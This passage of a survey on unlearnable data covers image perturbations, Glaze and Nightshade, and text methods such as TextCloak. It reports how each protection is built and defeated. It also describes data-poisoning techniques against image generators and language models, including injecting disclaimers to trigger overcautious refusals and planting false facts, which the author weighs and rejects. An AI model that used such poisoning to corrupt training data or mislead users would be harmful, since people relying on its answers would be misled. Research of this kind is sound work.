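| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

At 4/255, the original noise lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the robust noise lowered it by more than 40. But the robust noise had little effect on a different network, DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% when trained on pictures with the noise and 83.27% when trained on clean data. The robust noise also gave no protection at 4/255 unless it was designed to allow for the small random changes that trainers routinely make to pictures during training.

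Fu and colleagues also showed that the publisher's limit has to be larger than the trainer's, because otherwise the trainer's change can cancel the publisher's. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues defeated the robust noise this way. They ran adversarial training with a limit of 8/255, the same as the publisher's, and reached 87.07% accuracy when training on data with the robust noise, compared with 87.16% when training on clean data. The publisher cannot raise the limit much further, because people would see the noise.

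Adversarial training is slow, and in these tests it lowered accuracy on clean data by about 7 points, so a trainer might hesitate to use it on everything. The simplest of the faster methods, proposed by Liu, Zhao and Larson in 2023, is to turn the pictures grey. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reports that this raised accuracy from 21.2% to 93.0% on error-minimising noise and from 20.5% to 92.8% on the robust noise, evidently because much of the shortcut was in the colours.

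### Subtracting the shortcut

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had a more systematic way to remove noise that is the same for every picture in a class. They call it *orthogonal projection*. The trainer first fits a very simple model that gives one weight to each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture, separately for each of the ten classes. Such a model is too crude to recognise a cat in different poses, but it quickly finds a pattern that appears in every cat picture. The trainer then removes from each picture whatever part of it lies along the ten patterns:

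$$X_r = X - QQ^{\top}X$$

X is the set of altered pictures, and the columns of Q are the ten patterns after a standard step makes them perpendicular to one another. For the cats and dogs, this would amount to deleting the corner pixel. The trainer then trains an ordinary network on X_r.

This raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% on error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, and from 15.35% to 87.94% on One-Pixel Shortcut. Adversarial training had failed completely on One-Pixel Shortcut, because that method changes the pixel by far more than any limit the trainer would use.

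Projection worked less well on noise that differs from picture to picture. It brought accuracy to 65.17% on the individual version of error-minimising noise and made no difference to the robust noise. A combination of One-Pixel Shortcut and error-minimising noise resisted both methods, with accuracy at 12.22% under adversarial training and 39.43% under projection. Combining protections can therefore help a publisher somewhat, though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test the other countermeasures on this combination.

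They also tested whether a model with low accuracy had learned nothing. A classifier consists of a feature extractor and a final layer that turns features into an answer. They trained models on protected pictures, kept the extractors unchanged, and trained only a new final layer on 5,000 clean pictures, a tenth of the original training set. For comparison, they did the same with an extractor with random weights, which gave 35.97% accuracy.

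On the Adversarial Poisoning protection, the original model scored 7.96%, worse than guessing, but it scored 69.99% with the new final layer. Six of the eleven protections produced extractors that beat the random one by at least 10 points. Huang's noise protected the data much better in this test, with scores of 39.56% for the individual version and 34.09% for the class version, so models trained on it seem to have learned very little that was useful.

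This is more a diagnosis than a practical attack. Huang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained only on 10,000 clean pictures, twice as many, reaches 84.30% accuracy. But it confirms that for image classifiers, as for language models, wrong answers are weak evidence that a model has learned nothing.

Models seem to learn the useful features early in training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked a ResNet-18 training on protected pictures. For about three passes through the data, its accuracy rose on both the training pictures and the clean test pictures. Then training accuracy rose sharply and test accuracy collapsed. Similarly, the cat-and-dog model learns about ears before it starts relying on the pixel. Dang, Hu and colleagues built a training method that detects this moment and slows down learning, starting with the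 layers nearest the picture.

### Cleaning with other people's pictures

All of these methods depend on the training procedure or on the type of noise the publisher used. Jiang and colleagues wanted to turn the protected images back into ordinary ones, which they call *learnable examples*, so that anyone could use them for any purpose.

They used a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. The trainer first adds random noise to a protected picture until it hides the publisher's perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise and the perturbation together. At each step, a correction keeps the result close to the protected picture, both pixel by pixel and in the features that another network extracts. This works because the publisher requires the protected picture to look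 like the original, which makes it an excellent guide to the original.

Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion model on 10,000 unprotected pictures without labels. Accuracy on error-minimising noise rose from 21.2% to 93.1%, close to the 95.3% from training on clean pictures, and on the robust noise it rose to 92.2%. The unprotected pictures were the CIFAR-10 test set, which they also used to measure the final accuracy, and this overlap could have inflated the result. But accuracy still reached 92.1% when the diffusion model was trained only on pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, and 89.3% when it was trained only on photographs of house numbers.

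So the trainer doesn't need clean copies of the protected pictures, or even pictures of the same kinds of thing. The method did less well on protected CIFAR-100, which is harder to classify. The cleaner trained on house numbers gave 52.9% accuracy there, far above the 14.8% without cleaning but below the 78.8% for clean data.

### Mixing in clean pictures

A trainer can also leave the protected pictures as they are and add some clean ones. Huang and colleagues tested this in their original paper. Accuracy was 19.93% with noise on all of CIFAR-10, 86.85% with noise on 80% of it, and 91.90% with noise on 60%.

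The clean pictures accounted for nearly all of that accuracy. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so the 40,000 protected pictures had added only about 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues reasonably count this as a success for someone who only wants to keep their own pictures from being useful, but it doesn't help a publisher who wants to stop anyone from having a good classifier for the subject. When the researchers protected every bird picture and no others, the model failed on birds and worked normally on the rest. Hiding a subject therefore requires control of nearly every picture of it, which is the clean copy problem again.

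Clean pictures also help an adversarial trainer learn from the protected ones. In one test by Fu and colleagues, a trainer with a limit of 4/255 reached 48.16% accuracy when all the data carried the robust noise, and 79.41% when it used only the clean fifth of the data. Adding the protected pictures to that clean fifth raised accuracy to 88.09%, a gain of almost 9 points. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) likewise finds that existing methods protect less well when the publisher alters only part of the data. It proposes a noise meant to keep the altered part from adding much to what a model learns from the clean part.

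### Models that have already seen cats

In most of these experiments, the model starts with random parameters, but few people train models that way today. Most download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, because this takes less data and computation.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested how pretraining affects unlearnable examples by fine-tuning all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned network reached 84.10% accuracy on clean pictures. The table compares it with the same network trained from scratch. BAIT is the method Li and colleagues propose.

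| Protection | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Linearly separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game Unlearnable Examples | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The transferable noise was the second most effective against a model trained from scratch, but it did almost nothing against a pretrained model. The game-based noise seems to be an exception, but only on this network, since a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy on it. These trainers used the ordinary method of the day and did not try to defeat the protections, so even a careless trainer gets past most of the older ones.

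A network that starts from random parameters has to learn features that respond to ears before it can use ears to classify pictures, and it learns to use the noise first. A pretrained network already has those features. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell as they replaced more. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training on pictures with error-minimising noise. The parameters of the network trained from scratch barely moved, as one would expect if its loss fell quickly to zero, while those of the pretrained network moved about as much as they did on clean pictures.

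Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied where in the network the noise gets lost. They froze some pretrained layers, which trainers often do to save computation, and trained the others. With the first two blocks of ResNet-18 frozen, the model reached 64.93% accuracy when trained on images protected by error-minimising noise, and 79.27% when they were protected by autoregressive noise. With the last two blocks frozen, it reached only 12.41% on autoregressive noise.

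The early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, because natural pictures consist mostly of these. The noise lies more in fine detail. Wang and colleagues compared the features of a clean picture and its protected version after the first two frozen blocks. The features were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means the same direction), so little of the noise was left for the later layers to learn.

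Of all the results in the research on images, this one matters most for published findings, because a trainer who wants a language model to learn from a paper will almost always start with a pretrained model that can already read well. A perturbation therefore has to work despite everything the model already knows.

### BAIT

A publisher who responds by using a pretrained surrogate gains little with the older methods. When Li and colleagues recomputed error-minimising noise with an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate, accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%.

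Their own method, BAIT, makes a harder demand on the noise. The name stands for Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets. In the older methods, the noise for "ship" appears only on pictures of ships, so picture and noise always agree and a pretrained model can go by either. BAIT computes one pattern per class and requires the ship pattern to produce the answer "ship" even on a picture of a dog:

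$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)\right], \quad i \ne j$$

The condition on the right simulates the trainer, who fits the model to pictures of class i that carry the pattern for class i and the correct label. On the left, the publisher puts the pattern for another class j on the same pictures and adjusts it until the model predicts j. The publisher first chooses j as the wrong class to which the model assigns the highest probability, then chooses it at random, and finally chooses the class with the lowest probability. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three.

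This is a large improvement over the older noise, under the same limit of 8/255. The newer noise protects less completely on harder data. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% accuracy, the pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 20.77%, more than a third of the 55.73% it reached on clean pictures.

The headline figures also assume that the publisher knows a lot about the trainer. Li and colleagues computed the noise on an ImageNet-pretrained network and then tested it on that same pretrained network. This could matter, because a different noise, which Wang and colleagues built around one set of pretrained weights, was less effective when the trainer started from others. Accuracy rose from 28% with the original weights to 45% or more with other weights, including newer ones for the same network trained on the same ImageNet pictures.

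BAIT seems to transfer better to other models. With the same ImageNet surrogate, it held a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 to 20.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also beat the older methods on networks of other designs. But Li and colleagues found that vision transformers, a newer design, resisted unlearnable data more strongly, which they attributed to richer pretraining. Their pretrained models had been trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. A trainer in 2026 can start from models pretrained on far more data, and perturbations of face images have already worked poorly on CLIP, which is unlike the surrogates used to make them.

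The fine-tuning in these tests was also not very good. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points less than Huang and colleagues got by training from scratch, so more careful fine-tuning might also do better on protected images.

Li and colleagues did test BAIT against some countermeasures. It held accuracy to between 14 and 21% against three common ways of varying training pictures: Cutout, which blanks out a patch, and CutMix and Mixup, which combine pictures. It also withstood JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, until the quality setting fell to 10. The model then reached 68.08%, close to the 73.95% it reached with clean pictures compressed the same way. Li and colleagues play this down because such compression visibly damages the pictures, but a trainer doesn't need them to look good.

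Clean data weakens BAIT's protection as well. When a tenth of the pictures were clean, accuracy rose from 14.40% to 71.88%. Training on the clean tenth alone gave 67.57%, so the protected pictures added about 4 points. Pictures protected with error-minimising noise added almost 10. In a mixture, BAIT limits how much its own pictures help the model, and none of these methods does more than that.

In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) train a program to find the combination of distortions that most raises the loss of a model that has learned the shortcut. It chooses from up to 18 kinds, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes. A distortion that raises this loss has probably broken the shortcut. ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy when trained on distorted pictures that had been protected with error-minimising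 noise. UEraser, a 2023 method that uses only three kinds of distortion, reached 83.88% in the same test and 88 to 90% on five other protections. The new method did badly on some of those five when it had learned its distortions from error-minimising noise, falling to 22.10% on autoregressive noise. A trainer who doesn't know which protection a publisher used is therefore better off with UEraser.

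Dang, Sura and Xiong did not include BAIT among their six protections, and Li and colleagues did not test it against adversarial training, diffusion cleaning or orthogonal projection. Its resistance to Cutout and CutMix is weak evidence that it would survive those three methods. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a model trained from scratch on images with error-minimising noise stayed at about 25% accuracy with either Cutout or CutMix, but converting the images to greyscale or cleaning them with diffusion defeated the same noise. Orthogonal projection is the obvious next test, because BAIT adds one pattern per class, the kind of noise that projection removes best. Some researchers have turned from such tests to certified limits on how much any trainer could learn.

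## Altered artwork against image generators: Glaze and Nightshade

Image generators make new pictures from written descriptions, and artists worry that people will use them to copy their styles. A forger can download about 20 of an artist's works, fine-tune a free generator such as Stable Diffusion on them, and then request a picture of anything, such as a spaceship, in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fine-tuning took 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Many artists find customers by posting their work online, but in the paper's survey of more than 1,100 artists, 53% of those who post online expected to post less or take work down.

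Glaze and Nightshade both come from the University of Chicago group that built Fawkes. Glaze, released in March 2023, alters an artist's pictures to keep image generators from copying their style, which suits an illustrator who fears cheap imitations. Nightshade, which the group described that October, alters pictures so that they damage the generator of a company that trains on them without permission. A film studio that wants AI companies to pay for its pictures might prefer Nightshade.

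The two tools are also aimed at different trainers. Glaze has to work against someone who fine-tunes a model on one artist's pictures, most of them protected, while Nightshade has to work against a company that trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, nearly all of them unprotected.

### Changing the style but not the subject

Like a face recogniser, Stable Diffusion has a feature extractor, but it also has a decoder, which turns a feature vector back into a picture. Training teaches the part in between to produce a feature vector that fits a caption. The forger adds the artist's name to every caption, so the model learns to link the name with whatever features the pictures share.

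The Chicago group first tried Fawkes and LowKey on artwork, and both did poorly even with very visible changes. A generator's features record everything in a picture, including objects, positions and colours, and these tools spent their small allowance of change on all of it. Glaze spends it on style:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta| < p$$

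This is the Fawkes formula with a different target, and p is the limit on visible change. Ω(x, T) is a copy of x that another program has redone in a different style T. If Ines draws harbours in charcoal and T is thick oil paint, the copy shows the same boats in the same places, so moving the drawing's features towards the copy's mostly changes the style. A model fine-tuned on her altered drawings links her name to a style between charcoal and oil.

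Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on art by four working artists and 195 historical ones, and asked artists to judge the imitations. The artists rated the protection successful about 94% of the time, compared with under 5% when the forger trained on unaltered work. The figure stayed above 85% when the forger added noise, compressed the pictures, or used the kind of training that had defeated Fawkes.

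They had a good explanation for this. A face recogniser outputs a name, so a small remaining shift in the features usually doesn't change the result. A generator's output varies continuously, so even a small shift can produce strange brushwork that spoils the imitation. The raters also counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, which is reasonable because it wouldn't sell.

### Four ways round the protection

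In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) got very different results. They use the term *robust mimicry* for imitating an artist from protected pictures alone. They altered 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, using Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the altered pictures and generated new ones for ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse".

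For each prompt, five paid online raters compared a picture from this model with one from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work. The success rate for each artist is the share of the 50 votes that went to the model fine-tuned only on protected pictures. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference.

They tried four countermeasures. The simplest adds random noise to the pictures before training. DiffPure adds noise and then uses a second generator to remove both the noise and the perturbation, much like the diffusion cleaning of unlearnable examples. Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then runs the pictures through a program designed to enlarge and sharpen noisy images. IMPRESS++ is more complicated and needs access to the model's internals. The table gives the average success rates when the raters judged style.

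| Countermeasure | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| Random noise | 35.4% | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 27.8% | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| DiffPure | 37.6% | 37.4% | 31.0% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 41.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% |
| Best of the four | 51.2% | 53.4% | 52.4% |

Hönig and colleagues conclude that forgers can easily get round all three tools. I think the last row slightly overstates the forgers' success, because it takes whichever of the four pictures raters liked best for each prompt and compares it with a single picture from the unprotected model. The result would exceed 50% even if each method only matched that model. Against Noisy Upscaling alone, Glaze kept a small effect, with raters preferring the unprotected model's picture 58% of the time, but that is not much protection for an artist's livelihood.

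Even with no countermeasure (the first row), the forger won 31% of the votes on style, while Glaze's own tests implied 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to the fine-tuning script, which Ines can't control. They used a standard script. The one that Glaze's developers shared with them produced worse imitations even of unprotected art, perhaps because it ran an older version of Stable Diffusion.

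The raters also differed. Hönig's team used lay people because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. Lay people may miss flaws that an artist would see, but they are more like the customers a forger would sell to.

*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), by Glaze's developers, had already reported several limitations of one removal method, the original IMPRESS. One was that it did little to remove Glaze's protection from the work of artists the generator didn't already know. Noisy Upscaling doesn't have this weakness, with average success rates of 43.5% for the contemporary artists and 42.2% for the historical ones. Its success on style against Glaze varied widely, from 30% for one contemporary artist to 58% for another, and Glaze gives artists no way to find out how vulnerable their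 own work is.

### Learning to undo the tool

Anyone can run Glaze on a picture to get a before-and-after pair. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to train a diffusion model to turn protected pictures back into unprotected ones. They cleaned 20 protected paintings by one artist, using pairs made from only five or ten of his other works. A generator fine-tuned on the cleaned paintings no longer produced the irregular patterns caused by Glaze 2.1 or the blocks caused by Mist.

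Wang and colleagues' evidence on art is weaker than Hönig's because they show only sample pictures for one artist and used no raters. A forger with ten unprotected works also already has half of what they need for fine-tuning. The results on classifiers are stronger. With 500 pairs, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with error-minimising noise from 23.8% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with clean pictures. They suggest that protection services could check that users own the pictures they submit, but this would be difficult for a program that artists run on their own computers.

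Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) also trained their program, *LightShed*, on examples they made with the public tools. It detects whether a picture carries a perturbation, then estimates the perturbation and removes it. It caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and it also worked on Glaze. One trained model can therefore recognise the output of several tools. The team shares its code only on request and for research, which slows down copying but doesn't stop a well-staffed company from building a similar program.

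### A model that the perturbation does not fool

A trainer may be able to clean protected pictures without the tool. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.1 to remove ordinary random noise from about 2,000 public pictures. FLUX.1 is built differently from the Stable Diffusion models that most protections target. The fine-tuning took four hours on one consumer graphics card and used no protected pictures. The resulting program, EditorClean, cleans a new protected picture in about a minute.

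The researchers tested EditorClean on six protections, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade, and the task was editing pictures, not imitating a style. For 2,100 edits, they used a standard distance between sets of images to compare the results with edits of the original pictures. For Mist, the distance was 71.8 without cleaning, 47.2 after JPEG compression and 29.9 after EditorClean. It was 14.4 for edits of unprotected pictures that had gone through JPEG compression. So EditorClean removed most of the damage from Mist, but not all.

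A perturbation that protects artwork has to fool every capable image generator, because any generator it doesn't fool can redraw the picture without it. A forger can then use the nearly clean copy in any model, including the one the perturbation was designed for. Classifiers don't pose this problem, since a classifier that isn't fooled gives the right answer but doesn't produce a clean copy for other models. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary generators can defeat such schemes, and predicts that these generators will keep improving.

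### Sabotage with a hundred pictures

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that even a huge training set contains few pictures of any one thing, so a saboteur only has to outweigh those few. In a commonly used collection of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, and most nouns appear in less than 0.04%.

To attack "dog", Nightshade uses an image generator to produce typical pictures of cats. It then takes real photographs of dogs, with accurate captions, and changes each one slightly until its features resemble those of a cat picture. People still see a dog. A model that trains on enough of these images draws a cat when asked for a dog.

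Shan and colleagues mixed pictures altered with Nightshade into 100,000 ordinary ones and used them to update SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model. With 100 altered pictures, the model failed in 85% of its attempts to draw the targeted subject, and with 200 it failed in 96%. Attacking the word "dog" also damaged related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so rewording the request didn't help. When they attacked 250 words with 100 pictures each, the model became worse at generating images in general and scored below a generator from 2017.

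The figure of 100 altered pictures depends on the size of the update. If dogs were as common in the update as in the larger collection, the update had only about 100 new clean dog pictures to offset the altered ones. When the team trained a model from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean ones. If that ratio held for a set with 600,000 dog pictures, a saboteur would need 12,000 altered ones, which is a lot for one artist but not for a studio or a few thousand artists working together.

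In the original Nightshade paper, filters that look for unusual training loss, or for captions that don't fit the picture, caught fewer than half of the altered pictures. These filters were fairly general, and Nightshade's developers warned that a custom one might do better. LightShed, which was trained on Nightshade's own output, did much better.

If a company detects the altered pictures and discards them, the studio has kept them out of training, which Shan and colleagues count as a success. But LightShed can also remove the perturbation, so the company can keep the pictures in its training data.

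### Raising the trainer's costs

The best argument for both tools is that they can discourage unlicensed training even if they can be defeated. Companies can ignore requests to leave work out of training, and they save money by doing so. Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade raises the cost of ignoring these requests, because a developer cannot easily repair a damaged model and may have to go back to an older version, and any filter for altered pictures has to run over millions or billions of them. If using pictures without permission becomes expensive enough, companies may prefer to buy licences.

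A forger with 20 pictures by Ines could clean them with a program like EditorClean in 20 minutes, about as long as the fine-tuning takes. Glaze needs over a minute to protect one picture on a good graphics card, or seven minutes without one, so protecting the pictures takes at least as much computer time as cleaning them. The forger can also share the finished model, so nobody else has to repeat the work.

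A company would need far more computing to clean every picture in a large training set than to train a model on it. Cleaning 600 million pictures at a minute each would take 10 million hours, while the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours to train. But a company with a good detector would clean only the pictures it flagged, which would take 10,000 hours if one picture in a thousand were protected. Stable Diffusion's training cost roughly $4 an hour, and at that rate cleaning one picture costs about 7 cents. A company would therefore have no reason to pay more than 7 cents to license a picture, unless it risked a lawsuit.

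So the argument holds for trainers who don't check for altered pictures, and temporarily for those who have no detector. It is weakest for patient forgers, the people Glaze was made to stop.

### Updating the tool

Glaze's developers wrote that future methods might overcome it, and hoped it would help artists until laws caught up. Version 2.0 came out after Hönig's main study, and Hönig's team tested it on one artist's work. The perturbations were more visible than before, but Noisy Upscaling still removed them. The developers released version 2.1 in response to these attacks. On their website, they say that this version protects better, and that the effect of Noisy Upscaling varies a lot between styles and artists. They also acknowledge that the Hönig team's code produces better pictures than their own first reconstruction of the method did.

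As with Fawkes, updating Glaze does not protect pictures already collected. A forger needs only about 20, so most established artists have already posted enough. Shan and colleagues found that Glaze still worked when only a quarter of an artist's training pictures carried it, with raters judging it successful 87% of the time. But the forger in that test trained on all the pictures. A forger who sorted them by date could leave out any posted since Glaze was released, and the team concedes that the older ones are enough to copy an established style.

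Their survey suggests a better defence of temporary protection. Over 81% of the artists said their style had changed during their career, and half of those worried less about theft of their old style. A style can therefore become outdated in a way that a face hardly does. For a young artist whose work is still developing, protection that lasts two or three years may cover the period that matters.

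Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the approach as a whole. In their survey, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, they argue that models trained with current methods will always respond to faint signals that people ignore, so toolmakers will always be able to find new perturbations. They may well be right, but new perturbations help only with new pictures, and they also report that claims of protection most often fail against trainers who know about the protection.

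### When the secret is a fact

Much of what helps Glaze would not help the laboratory with the talvorine paper. Spoiling a style slightly is enough to make an imitation fail, but a model can still learn "41 °C" from a slightly spoiled document. An altered painting is also harder to clean than the paper, because a forger has to preserve the brushwork, which is easily damaged, while someone cleaning the paper needs to keep only one number.

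Glaze also deliberately leaves a picture's content alone. Shan and colleagues found that a captioning program could still describe the protected pictures correctly. If Ines drew a medicine bottle with "store below 41 °C" on the label, Glaze might disguise her charcoal style, but it isn't designed to hide the temperature.

Sabotage is more promising because so few documents mention talvorine, but it would also mislead pharmacists. The laboratory could post a hundred pages that give the melting point as 14 °C, and these might well outnumber the true ones. Artists can tolerate Nightshade because people still see a dog in the altered image, whereas a pharmacist who found one of these pages would read the wrong temperature. Even if the laboratory hid the pages from human readers, pharmacists who asked a chatbot would get the false figure. The saboteur could still get the right one by pasting the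 real paper into the same chatbot.

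## Altered text against language models: TextCloak and its predecessors

The talvorine paper consists mostly of text, so a method that worked only on pictures would do little for the laboratory. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to make text unlearnable as well. The most ambitious attempt so far is TextCloak, from July 2026, which uses one language model to rewrite text so that training on it harms another model.

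### Why words are harder to change than pixels

A program can brighten a pixel so slightly that nobody notices, but it can't change a word by such a small step. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, give the example of "I love you", which a single swap can turn into "I the you". Numbers are even harder to alter. The laboratory can't change the figure in "talvorine melts at 41 °C" at all, because even 40 or 42 would be wrong.

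Good changes are also harder to find in text than in pictures. With a picture, a program can calculate how brightening a pixel slightly would change the training loss, and adjust the pixel accordingly. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, but a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the program can do the calculation on those. Li and colleagues used this calculation to estimate how far the loss would fall if each word in the vocabulary replaced one in the text. Their program then made the best acceptable swap in each text, changing only one word.

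They found that preserving the text's meaning made it harder to protect. When they allowed fairly loose substitutes, the program replaced "charming" with "award-winning". A stricter limit produced "lovely", which is closer, but made it hard to find swaps that kept the text unlearnable. In one review, praise for a film's humor and lightness became praise for its humor and "commander-in-chief".

The elaborate search was also unnecessary. In a set of news articles sorted by topic, five substitute words per topic accounted for at least 90% of the swaps in nearly every case. The model was learning a telltale word, as an image classifier can learn a telltale pixel, so Li and colleagues tried plain symbols. Adding an exclamation mark to the end of every positive film review and an @ sign to the end of every negative one kept BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, from learning to judge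 reviews. When they marked only the world news articles, BERT recognised 1.5% of new world news articles and 93% of new articles on other topics.

A trainer could easily spot an @ sign at the end of half the reviews. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, made the telltale less conspicuous. Their method, RegText, inserts words that already occur in the dataset and go with one label, such as the name of a director whose films get good reviews. It scores each word w for each label y:

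$$\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)} - 2\log_2(1+F_w)$$

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and label occur together, p(w) and p(y) are how often each occurs at all, and F_w is the number of times the word appears. Java and colleagues added the second term to exclude common words like "good", which do show what a reviewer thought. With these settings, though, the effects of frequency in the two terms nearly cancel, so the score mostly measures how exclusively a word occurs with one label, and words that do so tend to be rare anyway.

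RegText worked on some much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged 91.6% of film reviews correctly before any fine-tuning, 97.8% after fine-tuning on clean reviews, and 87.5% after fine-tuning on reviews containing RegText's words. But on a mixed set of similar tasks, Mistral 7B's score rose from 15.4% to 57.9% after fine-tuning on altered data, most of the way to the 66.1% it reached with clean data.

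Both teams worked mainly on sorting texts into a few categories. Zhao and colleagues, who developed TextCloak, retested the two methods on multiple-choice exams, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Neither method lowered the average score by more than 2 percentage points.

### Setting off a model's caution

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, argue that modern language models understand the text despite such changes. Their own method, Disclaimer Injection, exploits safety training, which teaches most chatbots to treat dangerous requests differently from ordinary ones. Zhang and Sun put a legal warning in front of every training question, something like "Misuse of this information may lead to serious injury and prosecution." People skip such warnings, but a model fine-tuned on these questions starts to treat even harmless questions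 as safety matters.

On FreshQA, whose questions each ask for a single fact, Llama 3 8B got 39.7% right after fine-tuning on ordinary questions and 4.0% after fine-tuning on questions with warnings. On SimpleQuestions, a similar dataset, the scores were 55.3% and 26.5%. The comparison doesn't include the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the model failed to learn from the questions with warnings or got worse at something it could already do.

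Zhang and Sun also tested whether a trainer could defeat the method by having another model paraphrase the data first. Paraphrasing changed the results by less than 3%, but they told the paraphrasing model to preserve the meaning and constraints of each example, so it probably kept the warnings. A trainer could ask it to delete them. They acknowledge that the method may also fail on a model without safety training. The trainers most likely to misuse dangerous information have the least reason to choose a model with that training.

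### How TextCloak rewrites a question

TextCloak protects collections of questions and answers. It rewrites only the questions, and leaves the answers and any multiple-choice options as they were.

The rewriter starts out as a copy of Llama 3 8B, with instructions to add subtle hints or changes of framing without altering any facts. It takes a batch of questions and writes four alternative versions of the whole batch. For each version, the program gives a fresh copy of the surrogate model, Qwen3-8B, one step of fine-tuning on the rewritten questions, then measures its loss on a few clean questions that were not in the batch. The version earns a reward r:

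$$r = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \min(S_{\text{meaning}} - 0.9,\ 0) + \min(S_{\text{fluency}} - 0.9,\ 0)$$

The first term is the surrogate's loss on the clean questions, so a version that does more damage gets a higher reward. S_meaning uses a third model to measure how similar the original and rewritten texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical meaning. S_fluency uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how natural the two texts are. Each score reduces the reward only if it falls below 0.9. The program then adjusts the rewriter to make versions with above-average rewards more likely, and moves on to the next batch.

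Older methods, including error-minimising noise for images, push the model's loss on the altered data towards zero, on the assumption that the model will then do badly on other data. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is unreliable for language models, which have already learned so much in pretraining. TextCloak therefore directly rewards bad performance on other data.

The limits on meaning and fluency are only penalties, so a large enough loss can outweigh them. Suppose two versions of a text are both fluent, but one keeps the meaning (similarity 0.95) and produces a loss of 1.1, while the other garbles it (0.5) and produces a loss of 1.6. The garbled version scores higher, at 1.2 after a penalty of 0.4, against 1.1 for the other. This doesn't seem to have happened much in practice, since the finished texts had an average similarity of 0.95. Three human raters and three language models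 also scored their usefulness to readers at 2.91 out of 3, against 2.99 for the originals.

The changes can be very small. In one geometry problem, TextCloak added the phrase "After locating the other endpoint". Zhao and colleagues interpret the phrase as a shortcut that the model learns to rely on instead of working out the problem.

### What it did to Qwen3-8B

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on six datasets and tested it on new, unaltered questions. The table gives its scores in per cent.

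| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Clean data | RegText | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 37.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 39.9 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 72.9 |
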